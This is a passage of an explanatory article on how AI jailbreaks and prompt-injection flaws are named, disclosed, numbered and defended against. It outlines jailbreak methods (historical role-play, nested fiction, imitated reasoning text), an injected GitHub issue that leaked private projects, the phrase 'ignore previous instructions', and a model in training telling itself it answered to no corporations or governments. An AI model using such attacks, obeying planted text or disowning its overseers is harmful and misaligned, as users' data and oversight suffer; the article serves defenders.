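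Microsoft and Google can't tell from the label "prompt injection" alone whether a report qualifies for a bounty. A company may still fix a flaw that doesn't qualify, and Google and OpenAI both ask people to report jailbreaks even when they don't qualify.

### When is "we already know about that" a fair answer?

Companies have good reasons to merge similar reports. In July, the CVE Program (2026) held a forum on AI tools that find software flaws. Participants described a sharp increase in work, much of it from duplicates and false alarms. Suppose 40 people each send an email company a different poem that makes its assistant leak data through the same faulty image filter. One repair to the filter would stop all 40 attacks, so the company can reasonably treat them as one flaw.

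A 41st person then reports a leak that gets past the repaired filter through a form on an approved website. The existing repair doesn't stop this attack, so it would be a mistake to mark the report as a duplicate too, though a busy engineer might do so because the root cause and effect are the same as before. Under the CVE Program's current rules, which took effect on 25 August 2026, organisations that assign numbers should consider whether two flaws are "Independently Fixable" and, if so, give them different numbers.

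Microsoft typically doesn't pay bounties for reports in categories of flaw for which it is "actively investigating broad mitigations". This makes sense if a general repair is due next month, since there is little point in paying for more examples. But nobody knows how to repair prompt injection in general, so a company could investigate for years. In the meantime, researchers would have less reason to look for individual leaks that the company could close. Microsoft does say it reviews every report case by case.

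A company can also repair a flaw it already knew about, as Anthropic did after Ayush Paul's attack on Claude. A company can reasonably refuse money or credit for a report because the flaw was already known, but that is not a reason to refuse a repair if the attack still works.

### Two named jailbreaks and one without a name

CERT/CC published two notes on named jailbreaks in 2025. The first, *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions*, describes Time Bandit, which the researcher Dave Kuszmar reported. The user sets a conversation in some period of history and gradually moves from innocent questions to forbidden ones. Periods in the 1800s and 1900s worked best.

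When CERT/CC tried the Time Bandit jailbreak, ChatGPT removed the question for breaking the rules and then answered it. Historical role-play was a familiar kind of trick, but OpenAI could still learn from the report that removing a question didn't stop the model from answering it. OpenAI was notified on 16 December 2024 and had mitigated the problem by the time CERT/CC published its note 45 days later.

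The second note, CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), concerned many more companies. It begins with Inception, another of Kuszmar's findings, in which the user asks the AI to imagine a fictional scenario and then a second one inside it. CERT/CC lists eight affected services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. It considers the jailbreak low in severity on its own, but thinks the risk is greater because almost the same wording worked on every service.

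DeepSeek replied that Inception was a "traditional jailbreak attack" and not an "architectural-level vulnerability". It had a point about the technique, since people had been using fiction to jailbreak models for years. But CERT/CC's more interesting finding was that the same prompt worked on many services, and the age of the technique makes that finding worse because the companies had more time to prepare. CERT/CC's note lists DeepSeek among the affected services but also marks it as "Not Affected", apparently because of DeepSeek's reply.

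Cyber Security News put both the name and the word "new" in its headline, *New Inception Jailbreak Attack Bypasses ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, & Copilot*. The Hacker News (2025) wrote that the technique was "codenamed Inception", which makes it sound like a military operation. The same CERT/CC note describes another jailbreak, reported by Jacob Liddle, in which the user asks the AI how it should *not* answer a question and then switches between normal and forbidden requests. It worked on seven of the same eight services, but it had no name and did not make the headline. This is only weak evidence that the name affected coverage, because it is a single headline and CERT/CC also listed Inception first.

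A name can also make it easier to check whether an old jailbreak still works. SecurityWeek reports that the security company Kela succeeded with "Grandma", a known jailbreak in which the model plays a grandmother who shares dangerous information. Anyone testing a new model can add Grandma to a list of jailbreaks to try, which is harder to do with Liddle's discovery.

### Does publicity get flaws repaired?

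CERT/CC says that a marketing campaign doesn't make a flaw technically worse, but the attention it draws can force companies to change the order in which they work on flaws. An engineer who switches to repairing a famous flaw has to leave some other flaw for later, which was also the complaint about Badlock.

CERT/CC answers "Maybe" to the question of whether this is good or bad for security. The answer comes from a Taoist story in which a farmer's horse runs away and his neighbours call it bad luck. The farmer says, "Maybe." When the horse returns with several wild horses, the neighbours call it good luck, and he again says, "Maybe."

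Publicity about Clinejection got Cline to act, but Cline then deleted the wrong publishing token, which left the attacker able to tamper with a release. A calmer repair in January would probably have prevented that.

Publicity achieved less with Håkon Måløy's self-copying Word instructions, because Microsoft still had no repair for the whole class of attack after he published. Public pressure can change what engineers work on, but they still can't repair a flaw if nobody knows how.

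It is also unclear how much publicity helped stop Inception. CERT/CC says various companies changed their services, but the only company statement in its note is from DeepSeek, which promised just to keep improving its protections. The companies had at least 17 days' notice, so some may have acted before the press knew about the attack.

CERT/CC is more definite about what happens when companies threaten to sue researchers. It says the threat usually attracts more attention to the flaw. The threat also encourages people to look for other flaws and makes them less willing to report what they find. CERT/CC warns that companies "should not underestimate spite as a motivation for vulnerability discovery".

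### Which AI flaws get CVE numbers?

The CVE Program has taken a while to decide which AI cases should get CVE numbers. In January 2025 its AI working group asked members which they would number, and the CVE Board heard that the results were "surprisingly mixed". By October the group had drafted a playbook for organisations that release AI products. The group told the Board that most problems arise in the applications built around models rather than in the models themselves, which is close to Thacker's argument that prompt injection is rarely a vulnerability by itself.

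Under the CVE Program's rules, nobody may refuse to assign a CVE number just because a flaw involves AI. But getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection method doesn't normally count as a vulnerability. This seems to rule out many jailbreaks, since safety filters are imperfect. The rules make an exception for a specific flaw in how a filter was built, and Time Bandit might qualify because ChatGPT answered questions that it had already removed.

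Another CVE rule affects whether prompt injection counts as one flaw or thousands. It applies when a product is vulnerable because of something it uses. For example, an email assistant may be vulnerable because of another company's language model. If the model can be used securely, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own CVE number. Otherwise, all the vulnerable products share one.

Whether flaws in different products should share a CVE number depends on whether anyone can use a language model securely. This is fairly easy for a chatbot with no private data or tools, but much harder for an assistant that has to read strangers' emails, look through private files and send messages. When the organisation assigning the numbers isn't sure, it should give each product its own. The separate numbers for GitLab's flaw and EchoLeak are consistent with this.

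An old weakness can also become a new vulnerability under these rules if technology or attitudes change. Sending data unencrypted was once normal, and people now report it as a flaw. A prompt injection may therefore still deserve a number even if people have always known that models behave this way.

In doubtful cases, the rules favour assigning a number so that people can discuss the problem. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* includes a record from November 2026 for OpsTree REMS, where users could get the chat assistant to reveal its hidden instructions. Somebody who did the same to ChatGPT would probably not get a number from OpenAI, because the flaw would be on OpenAI's servers.

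The CVE Program's rules give a researcher frustrated by a company's refusal one more reason to publish early. If a flaw is already public and the responsible company refuses to assign it a CVE number, or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a higher body in the program has to decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If the body decides that it is, it must have another organisation assign a number. If the flaw is still secret, a researcher whose report the company rejects has to go through a dispute process instead.

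### What if nobody can repair it completely?

Coordinated disclosure is simplest when one company owns the flaw and can finish repairing it. No single company owned the Inception flaw or could finish repairing it. According to CERT/CC's records, five of the affected companies received notice 50 days before publication, Meta 38 days and X only 17. A longer wait would have been fairer to X, but it would also have given the other companies more time to leak the details. And if one company had blocked the prompt early, anyone who noticed could have tried it on the other companies' systems.

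Someone who finds a flaw in an AI product may not know whom to tell. Zafran, a security company, points out that the fault could lie in the model, the document retrieval system, the code that runs tools, the data or the configuration. Microsoft wants researchers to report flaws in OpenAI's model directly to OpenAI. But someone who sees Copilot obey a malicious email can't necessarily tell which company's part failed, and each company could sincerely believe the other should deal with it.

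The usual end date for secrecy also doesn't make sense for jailbreaks. OpenAI asks researchers to keep a flaw secret until there is a solution or "sufficient mitigation". For an ordinary bug, that means a patch, but a company can block one wording of a jailbreak while a slightly different one still works. Waiting for a complete solution could mean never publishing, so somebody has to decide how much mitigation is sufficient.

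To earn a reward, researchers must give Google time to fix the bug, but they can otherwise choose what to publish. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* summarizes the policy as "we buy bugs, not silence". The reward gives researchers a reason to wait only if their report qualifies for it, so a company that tells someone their jailbreak is out of scope loses some influence over when they publish it.

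Proposals for reform have mostly been modest. The CVE Board supported publishing case studies to show which flaws should get CVE numbers, but its members disagreed about how to handle disputes. Some wanted a group with several perspectives to make final decisions, while others preferred to keep both sides' opinions in the record and let readers judge. Recording both opinions would be less tidy but more honest in a case like GrafanaGhost, where the company and the researchers disagree about what the victim has to do for the attack to work.

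At the CVE Program's forum, Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys suggested that records do more to show how flaws combine. For EchoLeak, such a record could list the faulty link filter and the Teams relay separately, so that other companies could check for each. Stig Palmquist, who works with open-source developers, wanted stronger rewards for repairing flaws, not just finding them. The forum was about flaws found by AI, but his idea might help even more with flaws in AI, because new prompt injections are much easier to find than to stop.

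Reports of jailbreaks would also be more useful if they gave success rates. An ordinary bug usually works every time, but the same jailbreak may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Suppose a company changes something after a researcher reports a prompt, and the prompt then fails three times in a row. If it originally worked nine times in ten, the change almost certainly helped, because the chance of three failures without it would be one in a thousand (0.1³). If it originally worked one time in ten, three failures would be likely even without a repair (0.9³ ≈ 73%). CERT/CC's note on Inception gives no success rates, so a company that tried the prompt a few times and saw it fail would have had little idea whether its repair had worked.

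## When does naming a whole class of attacks help defenders?

People who dislike names for single bugs often accept names for whole classes of attack. Red Hat had warned its customers not to judge a flaw by its logo, but it saw some merit in Spectre and Meltdown, two names from January 2018 for flaws in processors. Processors save time by running some instructions before checking whether they should. If they shouldn't have, they discard the result but leave traces that an attacker can use to work out secrets such as passwords.

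Red Hat doubts that the names got the flaws fixed any more effectively than CVE numbers would have. But it says they made conversations easier and introduced people to the basic idea quickly, which it considers vital for the "Spectre-like" flaws that researchers found later. An engineer who understood Spectre could hear "Spectre-like" and know roughly what to expect. The name "Badlock", by contrast, was of little further use once people had installed the patch.

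This is Red Hat's opinion, not a measurement. Red Hat also thinks the shorthand "Spectre and Meltdown" disguised how complicated the flaws were. Spectre alone covered two CVE identifiers. The mother of the Red Hat employee who wrote the article called the flaws "that melty ghost thing", so she roughly remembered the names without learning what they referred to.

### How did "prompt injection" get its name?

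On 3 May 2022, Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble emailed OpenAI about a flaw in GPT-3, an early large language model. OpenAI confirmed receipt within half an hour, according to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). According to Wikipedia, Cefalu called the flaw "command injection". Preamble kept its report private, so other developers could not learn from it.

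The flaw became public in September, when Riley Goodside demonstrated it on Twitter (Selvi, *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, 2022). On 12 September, Willison wrote that the "obvious name" for it should be prompt injection. Ten days later, Preamble published its report, which used Willison's term. In a comment under Schneier's *Prompt Injection/Extraction Attacks Against AI Systems* (2022), Cefalu explained that he was going public because of that month's news and because someone had used the attack in the wild.

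Cefalu's term, "command injection," spent four months in private emails, so it is unfair to compare its uptake with that of "prompt injection." The newer name did have an advantage, because "command injection" already meant a broad class of flaws in ordinary software. A developer searching for that term would have found decades of advice about other problems.

The new name also pointed to the cause by comparing the attack to SQL injection. Hackaday's *What's Old Is New Again* (2022), published four days after Willison's post, describes the attack as "SQL injection in a nutshell". The comparison did not supply a fix, however. Willison, who had made it, wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), published the same day as the Hackaday article, that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection.

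### Why did people start using it to mean jailbreaking?

By March 2024, Willison was complaining that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. His test is whether an application joins trusted and untrusted text. If it doesn't, "it's not prompt injection", he writes in a passage quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*.

Willison attributes the confusion to people guessing what a new term means instead of looking it up. He thought the meaning of "prompt injection" would be obvious to anyone who knew about SQL injection, but many people didn't, and they guessed that it meant injecting a bad prompt into a chatbot. He wrote a post explaining the difference, but says nobody read it.

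Even an expert can misunderstand what the name of an attack covers. Sander Schulhoff runs HackAPrompt, a competition in which people attack AI models. In Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* (2024), he says he thought of jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection until a discussion with Willison and others changed his mind. He had looked for clear, agreed definitions when he wrote the competition's research paper, but found none. Some of the blame therefore belongs to the people who used the term before anyone had defined it carefully.

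The confusion matters because developers may decide that prompt injection is someone else's problem. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, says that developers who equate it with jailbreaking often ignore it, since they don't mind if a model embarrasses its maker by giving out a recipe for napalm. Schulhoff's corrected article may not change their minds, because its example of prompt injection, a user getting a book-recommendation site to threaten the president, is also mostly embarrassing. Developers would have more reason to worry about a stranger's email that gets an assistant to forward the user's password-reset emails.

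Willison himself sometimes applies the term "prompt injection" loosely. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that a model in training had written itself extra instructions while summarising its own work. The model told itself, for example, that it did not answer to corporations or governments. Willison filed this under prompt injection, although no outsider had written any of the text.

### The lethal trifecta

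For his next term, Willison tried the opposite approach. He chose "lethal trifecta" partly because nobody can guess what it means. Willison hopes that people who hear it will wonder what the three things are and search for his description. They are:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning anything an attacker could have written
- the ability to communicate with the outside in a way that could leak data

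An AI agent with all three is vulnerable to data theft by prompt injection. GitHub's tool for AI assistants provided all three, so a stranger's public issue could expose a programmer's private projects. Invariant Labs demonstrated this by writing an issue that claimed the project's author wasn't famous enough. In it, they told the assistant to write about him in the project's introduction and include everything it found, since he "does not care about privacy". The assistant then made a public proposal that described his private projects, one of which contained plans for a move to South America.

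The design rule is to remove one of the three. The owner could give the assistant access only to public projects, so it would have no secrets to publish. The assistant could read only issues written by people the owner trusts, so it would never see the stranger's request. Or the assistant could write the proposal and leave the owner to publish it, which gives the owner a chance to notice the plans for South America.

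The first two options work however cleverly the attacker writes the issue, while a filter that looks for malicious text has to recognise it every time. Willison considers a filter that catches 99% of attacks a failure. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts will succeed is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The trifecta also helps defenders recognize a danger that a list of bugs would leave out. Someone might connect an assistant to a calendar, which holds private data, and to a tool that opens web pages. The web tool provides the other two ingredients, because an attacker can write a page that the assistant reads, and the assistant can leak a secret by putting it in the address of a page it requests. Both tools may work as their makers intended, so neither maker has a vulnerability to fix. Only the person who combined them can see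 the problem, and Willison doesn't think it is reasonable to expect ordinary users to do so.

It can also be hard to tell whether an agent has one of the three. In May 2026, Willison described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email its own user without asking for approval. The messages could contain images from other websites, so opening a message could send an attacker links for downloading the user's files. A developer who checked the design against the trifecta might have wrongly concluded that these emails didn't count as communicating with the outside, because they went to the agent's own user.

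OpenAI has since applied the rule in ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, although it may not have got the idea from the term. The mode, which reached personal accounts in June 2026, limits the requests that ChatGPT can send out. Malicious instructions can still get in and make an answer wrong, but attackers have fewer ways to get data out. OpenAI's security chief says the mode isn't for everyone because it removes some functionality. Willison approves of it, and infers that ChatGPT's normal settings don't provide robust protection against determined data thieves.

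Some people object to the word "lethal" in "lethal trifecta" because the attacker steals data and nobody dies. The word is jarring to readers who worry about AI that could literally kill people. Security people do use such words loosely, but the objection is fair. The meaning of "the agent trifecta" would have been just as hard to guess, and "lethal" suggests a severity that depends entirely on the data. An assistant that could leak only trivial information might have all three ingredients too.

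People have also started to use the term for something other than a design rule. When Anthropic published good results from safety tests of Claude Code's auto mode, an employee joked that the company should have called the post "defeating the lethal trifecta". In auto mode, a second model judges whether each action is safe. But an agent in this mode can still have all three ingredients, and its safety then depends on the second model's judgment. Willison would love to believe that Anthropic has solved the problem, but wants more independent confirmation.

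### Meta's Rule of Two

Willison points out that the trifecta covers only data theft. An agent that cannot send anything to the attacker could still delete its owner's files on the attacker's instructions.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) deals with this by broadening the last ingredient. Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs
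- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally

To "change state" is to alter something, such as by deleting a file or making a payment. Suppose an assistant reads its owner's email and can delete files but cannot send messages. It doesn't have the full trifecta, because it cannot leak data, but it has all three of Meta's properties, so Meta wouldn't let it act without supervision. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, says that the rule "neatly solves" the trifecta's one problem. The security researcher Michael Bargury, in his blog post *Agents Rule of Two* (mbgsec, 2025), was glad that Meta admitted in writing that prompt injection is an unsolved weakness in all language models.

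Meta applies the rule to an imaginary Email-Bot that receives a spam email with instructions to forward the contents of the inbox. Removing [A] limits the bot to reading email from trusted senders. Removing [B] limits it to something like a test environment with no real data, which is safe but makes it little use for handling the owner's email. Removing [C] means it can write only to trusted recipients, or a person has to check each draft. Only the version in which a person checks drafts could still summarise a stranger's message and then reply to it.

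A weakness of the rule is that developers have to know what counts as a sensitive system. Its diagram originally labelled every pair of properties "safe", and critics pointed out that an agent with [A] and [C] can do damage without seeing any private data. Meta changed the label to "lower risk". The rule does cover this case, because an agent that can damage something important has access to a sensitive system and therefore also has [B].

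But developers may not realise that it does. Cline's developers could have concluded that their issue bot had only [A] and [C], because the bot itself had no access to the important secrets. They would have overlooked the cache it shared with the publishing job.

When an agent needs all three properties, Meta requires supervision, usually by a person who approves the agent's actions. Meta acknowledges that people may approve a warning blindly, and a study that Anthropic published in August 2026 gives some evidence of how often they do. In the study, 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked for permission before acting. Partway through, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Willison reports that only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while Anthropic's auto mode would have blocked 89% of such commands. Anthropic was making the case for its own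 feature, and people may be less careful in a study than with their own files. Even so, a developer who adds an "OK" button to an agent with all three properties may comply with Meta's rule without making the agent much safer.

The phrase "within a session" can also cause problems. Meta counts a session as new if the agent starts with nothing in its context (the text the model is currently working from). But if the agent has long-term memory, an instruction that an attacker planted in one session can return in a later one, so the developer would have to count the memory as untrustworthy input.

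Other companies have picked up both terms, which suggests they are useful. McKerchar's *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article from the security company Sophos, uses them to explain how to limit the damage an agent can do. But his version of the last property in the Rule of Two is "changing state externally", while Meta's covers any change of state. Someone who learned the rule from McKerchar might not think an agent that deletes files on its owner's computer has this property.

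### Is the comparison with SQL injection dangerous?

Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025) reports that two years earlier the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had said prompt injection might be the "SQL injection of the future". In December 2025, David C, one of the NCSC's technical directors, called the comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*.

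He argues that the fix for SQL injection doesn't carry over to language models. Programmers can stop SQL injection by giving the user's input its own slot in a command, because the database never runs what is in the slot. A language model has no such slot, because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. For example, a recruiter's system might use a model to score a CV that contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate. The developer can put markers around the CV or train the model not to follow instructions inside it. Both measures help, but the model's output still depends on all the text, including the hidden instruction.

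Someone who expects something like the database slot may therefore wait for a complete fix that never arrives, or buy a product that claims to be one. David C suggests calling a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In a confused deputy attack, somebody with few privileges gets a more privileged program to act for them. Programmers can usually fix this, but he argues that nobody can fully fix it in a language model, and that programmers should instead limit what the model can do after someone has confused it.

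He relays a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger can't search the owner's inbox, so an assistant that has just read a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. This would have stopped EchoLeak, the attack in which an outsider's email made Microsoft's Copilot leak internal data. It would also be inconvenient, because an assistant asked to compare a stranger's offer with last year's contract would lose access to the contract as soon as it read the offer.

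David C says he has noticed the misunderstanding among many security professionals with web application experience, but he gives no figures, so it is unclear how many people the comparison with SQL injection has misled. People first described SQL injection in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, when websites everywhere relied on databases and few had protected them. He fears the same pattern as companies build AI into most of their software. The comparison is therefore useful for warning developers what happens when they ignore a class of flaws, though it is a poor guide to fixing this one.

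A 2026 paper by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell offers another name, "role confusion", which points to a different part of the problem. They found that models judge where a piece of text came from largely by its style. In one example, a user asks for help making an illegal drug and adds a passage in the style of the model's private reasoning, claiming that the rules allow this for anyone wearing green. When the researchers changed the style of such passages but kept their meaning, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%, according to Willison. A developer thinking about SQL injection would be unlikely to try changing the style of untrusted text. But one attack in ten still worked, even though the attackers weren't trying to get around the rewriting.

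### Does "prompt injection" make defenders look in the wrong place?

Bargury's criticism is broader than the NCSC's, but in mbgsec's *AIjacking Goes Beyond Prompt Injection* he also credits the term with giving AI researchers the idea of separating trusted from contaminated data, which led to new defences. He says it also let security managers apply what they had learned from SQL injection. Many had lived through it, so they didn't need convincing that the new problem was important or that it was theirs to solve.

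He thinks the term has since become too reassuring, because it suggests that an AI behaves well unless something malicious gets in. Defenders then concentrate on keeping malicious text out. In his view, the AI was never reliable, since companies train it on internet data, and it may pursue its user's goals, an attacker's or its own. An attacker can also change the agent's surroundings or plant traps in its training data.

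The later "confused environment attack" on Claude Code supports him. A company that could find all hidden instructions would still have been vulnerable, because the attack didn't depend on them.

If Bargury is right about training data, the lethal trifecta is harder to avoid. Every model would contain some untrusted content, so developers could no longer make an agent safe by controlling what it reads. They would have to cut off its access to private data or its ability to communicate externally. That rule is probably too strict for most companies today, because attackers can email an agent much more easily than they can tamper with its model's training data.

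mbgsec proposes "AIjacking" instead, which emphasises the outcome: an attacker takes over an AI and can use its access and tools. An earlier suggestion of Bargury's, "Remote Copilot Execution", dated quickly because people stopped using "copilot" as a general word for AI assistants. "AIjacking" passes Willison's test fairly well, since most people's guess would be close. It could still be mistaken for a branded attack like CometJacking. And because it covers every way of taking over an agent, it gives a developer less help in finding the cause. "Promptware", the proposal to treat malicious prompts as malware, has a similar emphasis on what happens after the attacker gets in.

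A team repairing a system needs to know the cause, while someone deciding how much access to give an agent mostly needs to know what a takeover could lead to. They have no obvious reason to use the same word.

### What can a defender do with a catalogue?

Several organisations publish numbered lists of attacks or risks. The non-profit OWASP has a top ten for applications built on language models, in which LLM01 is prompt injection and LLM06 is "excessive agency", meaning that an AI system has more power than it needs. A short list like this helps a developer decide what to look at first. From these two entries, a developer might also decide both to make malicious instructions less likely to work and to remove tools that an assistant doesn't need.

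MITRE's ATLAS catalogue describes and numbers techniques that attackers use against AI systems. Two companies can use the numbers to compare incidents without first agreeing on names for the techniques. A security team can also use the catalogue to check which techniques its alarms would detect and which ones they would miss.

Both lists classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, according to Pillar Security's *The Terminology Problem Causing Security Teams Real Risks*. Pillar sees some logic in this, because both attacks use crafted text to manipulate a model. But it complains that product pages promise "prompt injection protection" without specifying which attacks. A hospital could buy a product that stops patients from getting rude answers out of its chatbot and wrongly believe its records are protected from malicious emails.

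MITRE can reasonably group attacks under one name and still keep separate entries in its CWE, because the CWE lists weaknesses instead of attack techniques. Two attacks whose malicious text looks alike may need different fixes.

The US standards agency NIST is useful for planning more general defenses. OpenAI's guide to agent security for businesses cites OWASP's lists, NIST's work on standards for AI agents, and NIST's older guidance on "zero trust", an approach in which a system checks every request instead of trusting anything already inside the network. The guide recommends controls that still work when an agent is mistaken or misaligned, and a company can set these up without knowing which named attack it will face.

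At the other extreme, the security company CrowdStrike (2026) has a numbered list of over 200 prompt injection techniques, including 18 added in July 2026. It calls this the industry's largest taxonomy and sells a product that detects such attacks. Length alone doesn't make a list useful, since someone could always make a longer one.

Most of the five new entries that CrowdStrike describes in detail concern how the attacker writes the instructions. One technique splits an instruction into harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble, and another adds a rule that stays inactive until a particular word appears. Testers can use these techniques to try more than "ignore previous instructions", and a model that fails on one of them has a problem that should be investigated.

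Passing every test would mean much less, because a defence could do well against a fixed list of 200 techniques and still fail against a patient attacker who adapts to it. Willison describes *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, who attacked 12 published defences. Most of the defences had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. The researchers kept adapting their attacks to each defence, and got past most of them over 90% of the time. About 500 human attackers, competing for $20,000 in prizes, defeated all 12.

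The long list is more useful for describing an attack that has already happened. CrowdStrike argues that the label "prompt injection" isn't enough, because one incident may combine several techniques. Investigators who record each technique can tell which control failed. Researchers can similarly break a named jailbreak down into the tricks it combines.

One of the new entries covers how an attack reaches the model. An employee pastes a customer's note into the company's records, unaware that it contains hidden instructions, and later asks the AI assistant for a summary. CrowdStrike advises security teams to consider every source of text the model reads, including files, emails, memory and the output of other tools. A team has a reasonable chance of listing all of these sources for its own assistant, but it can't list every way to phrase an attack.
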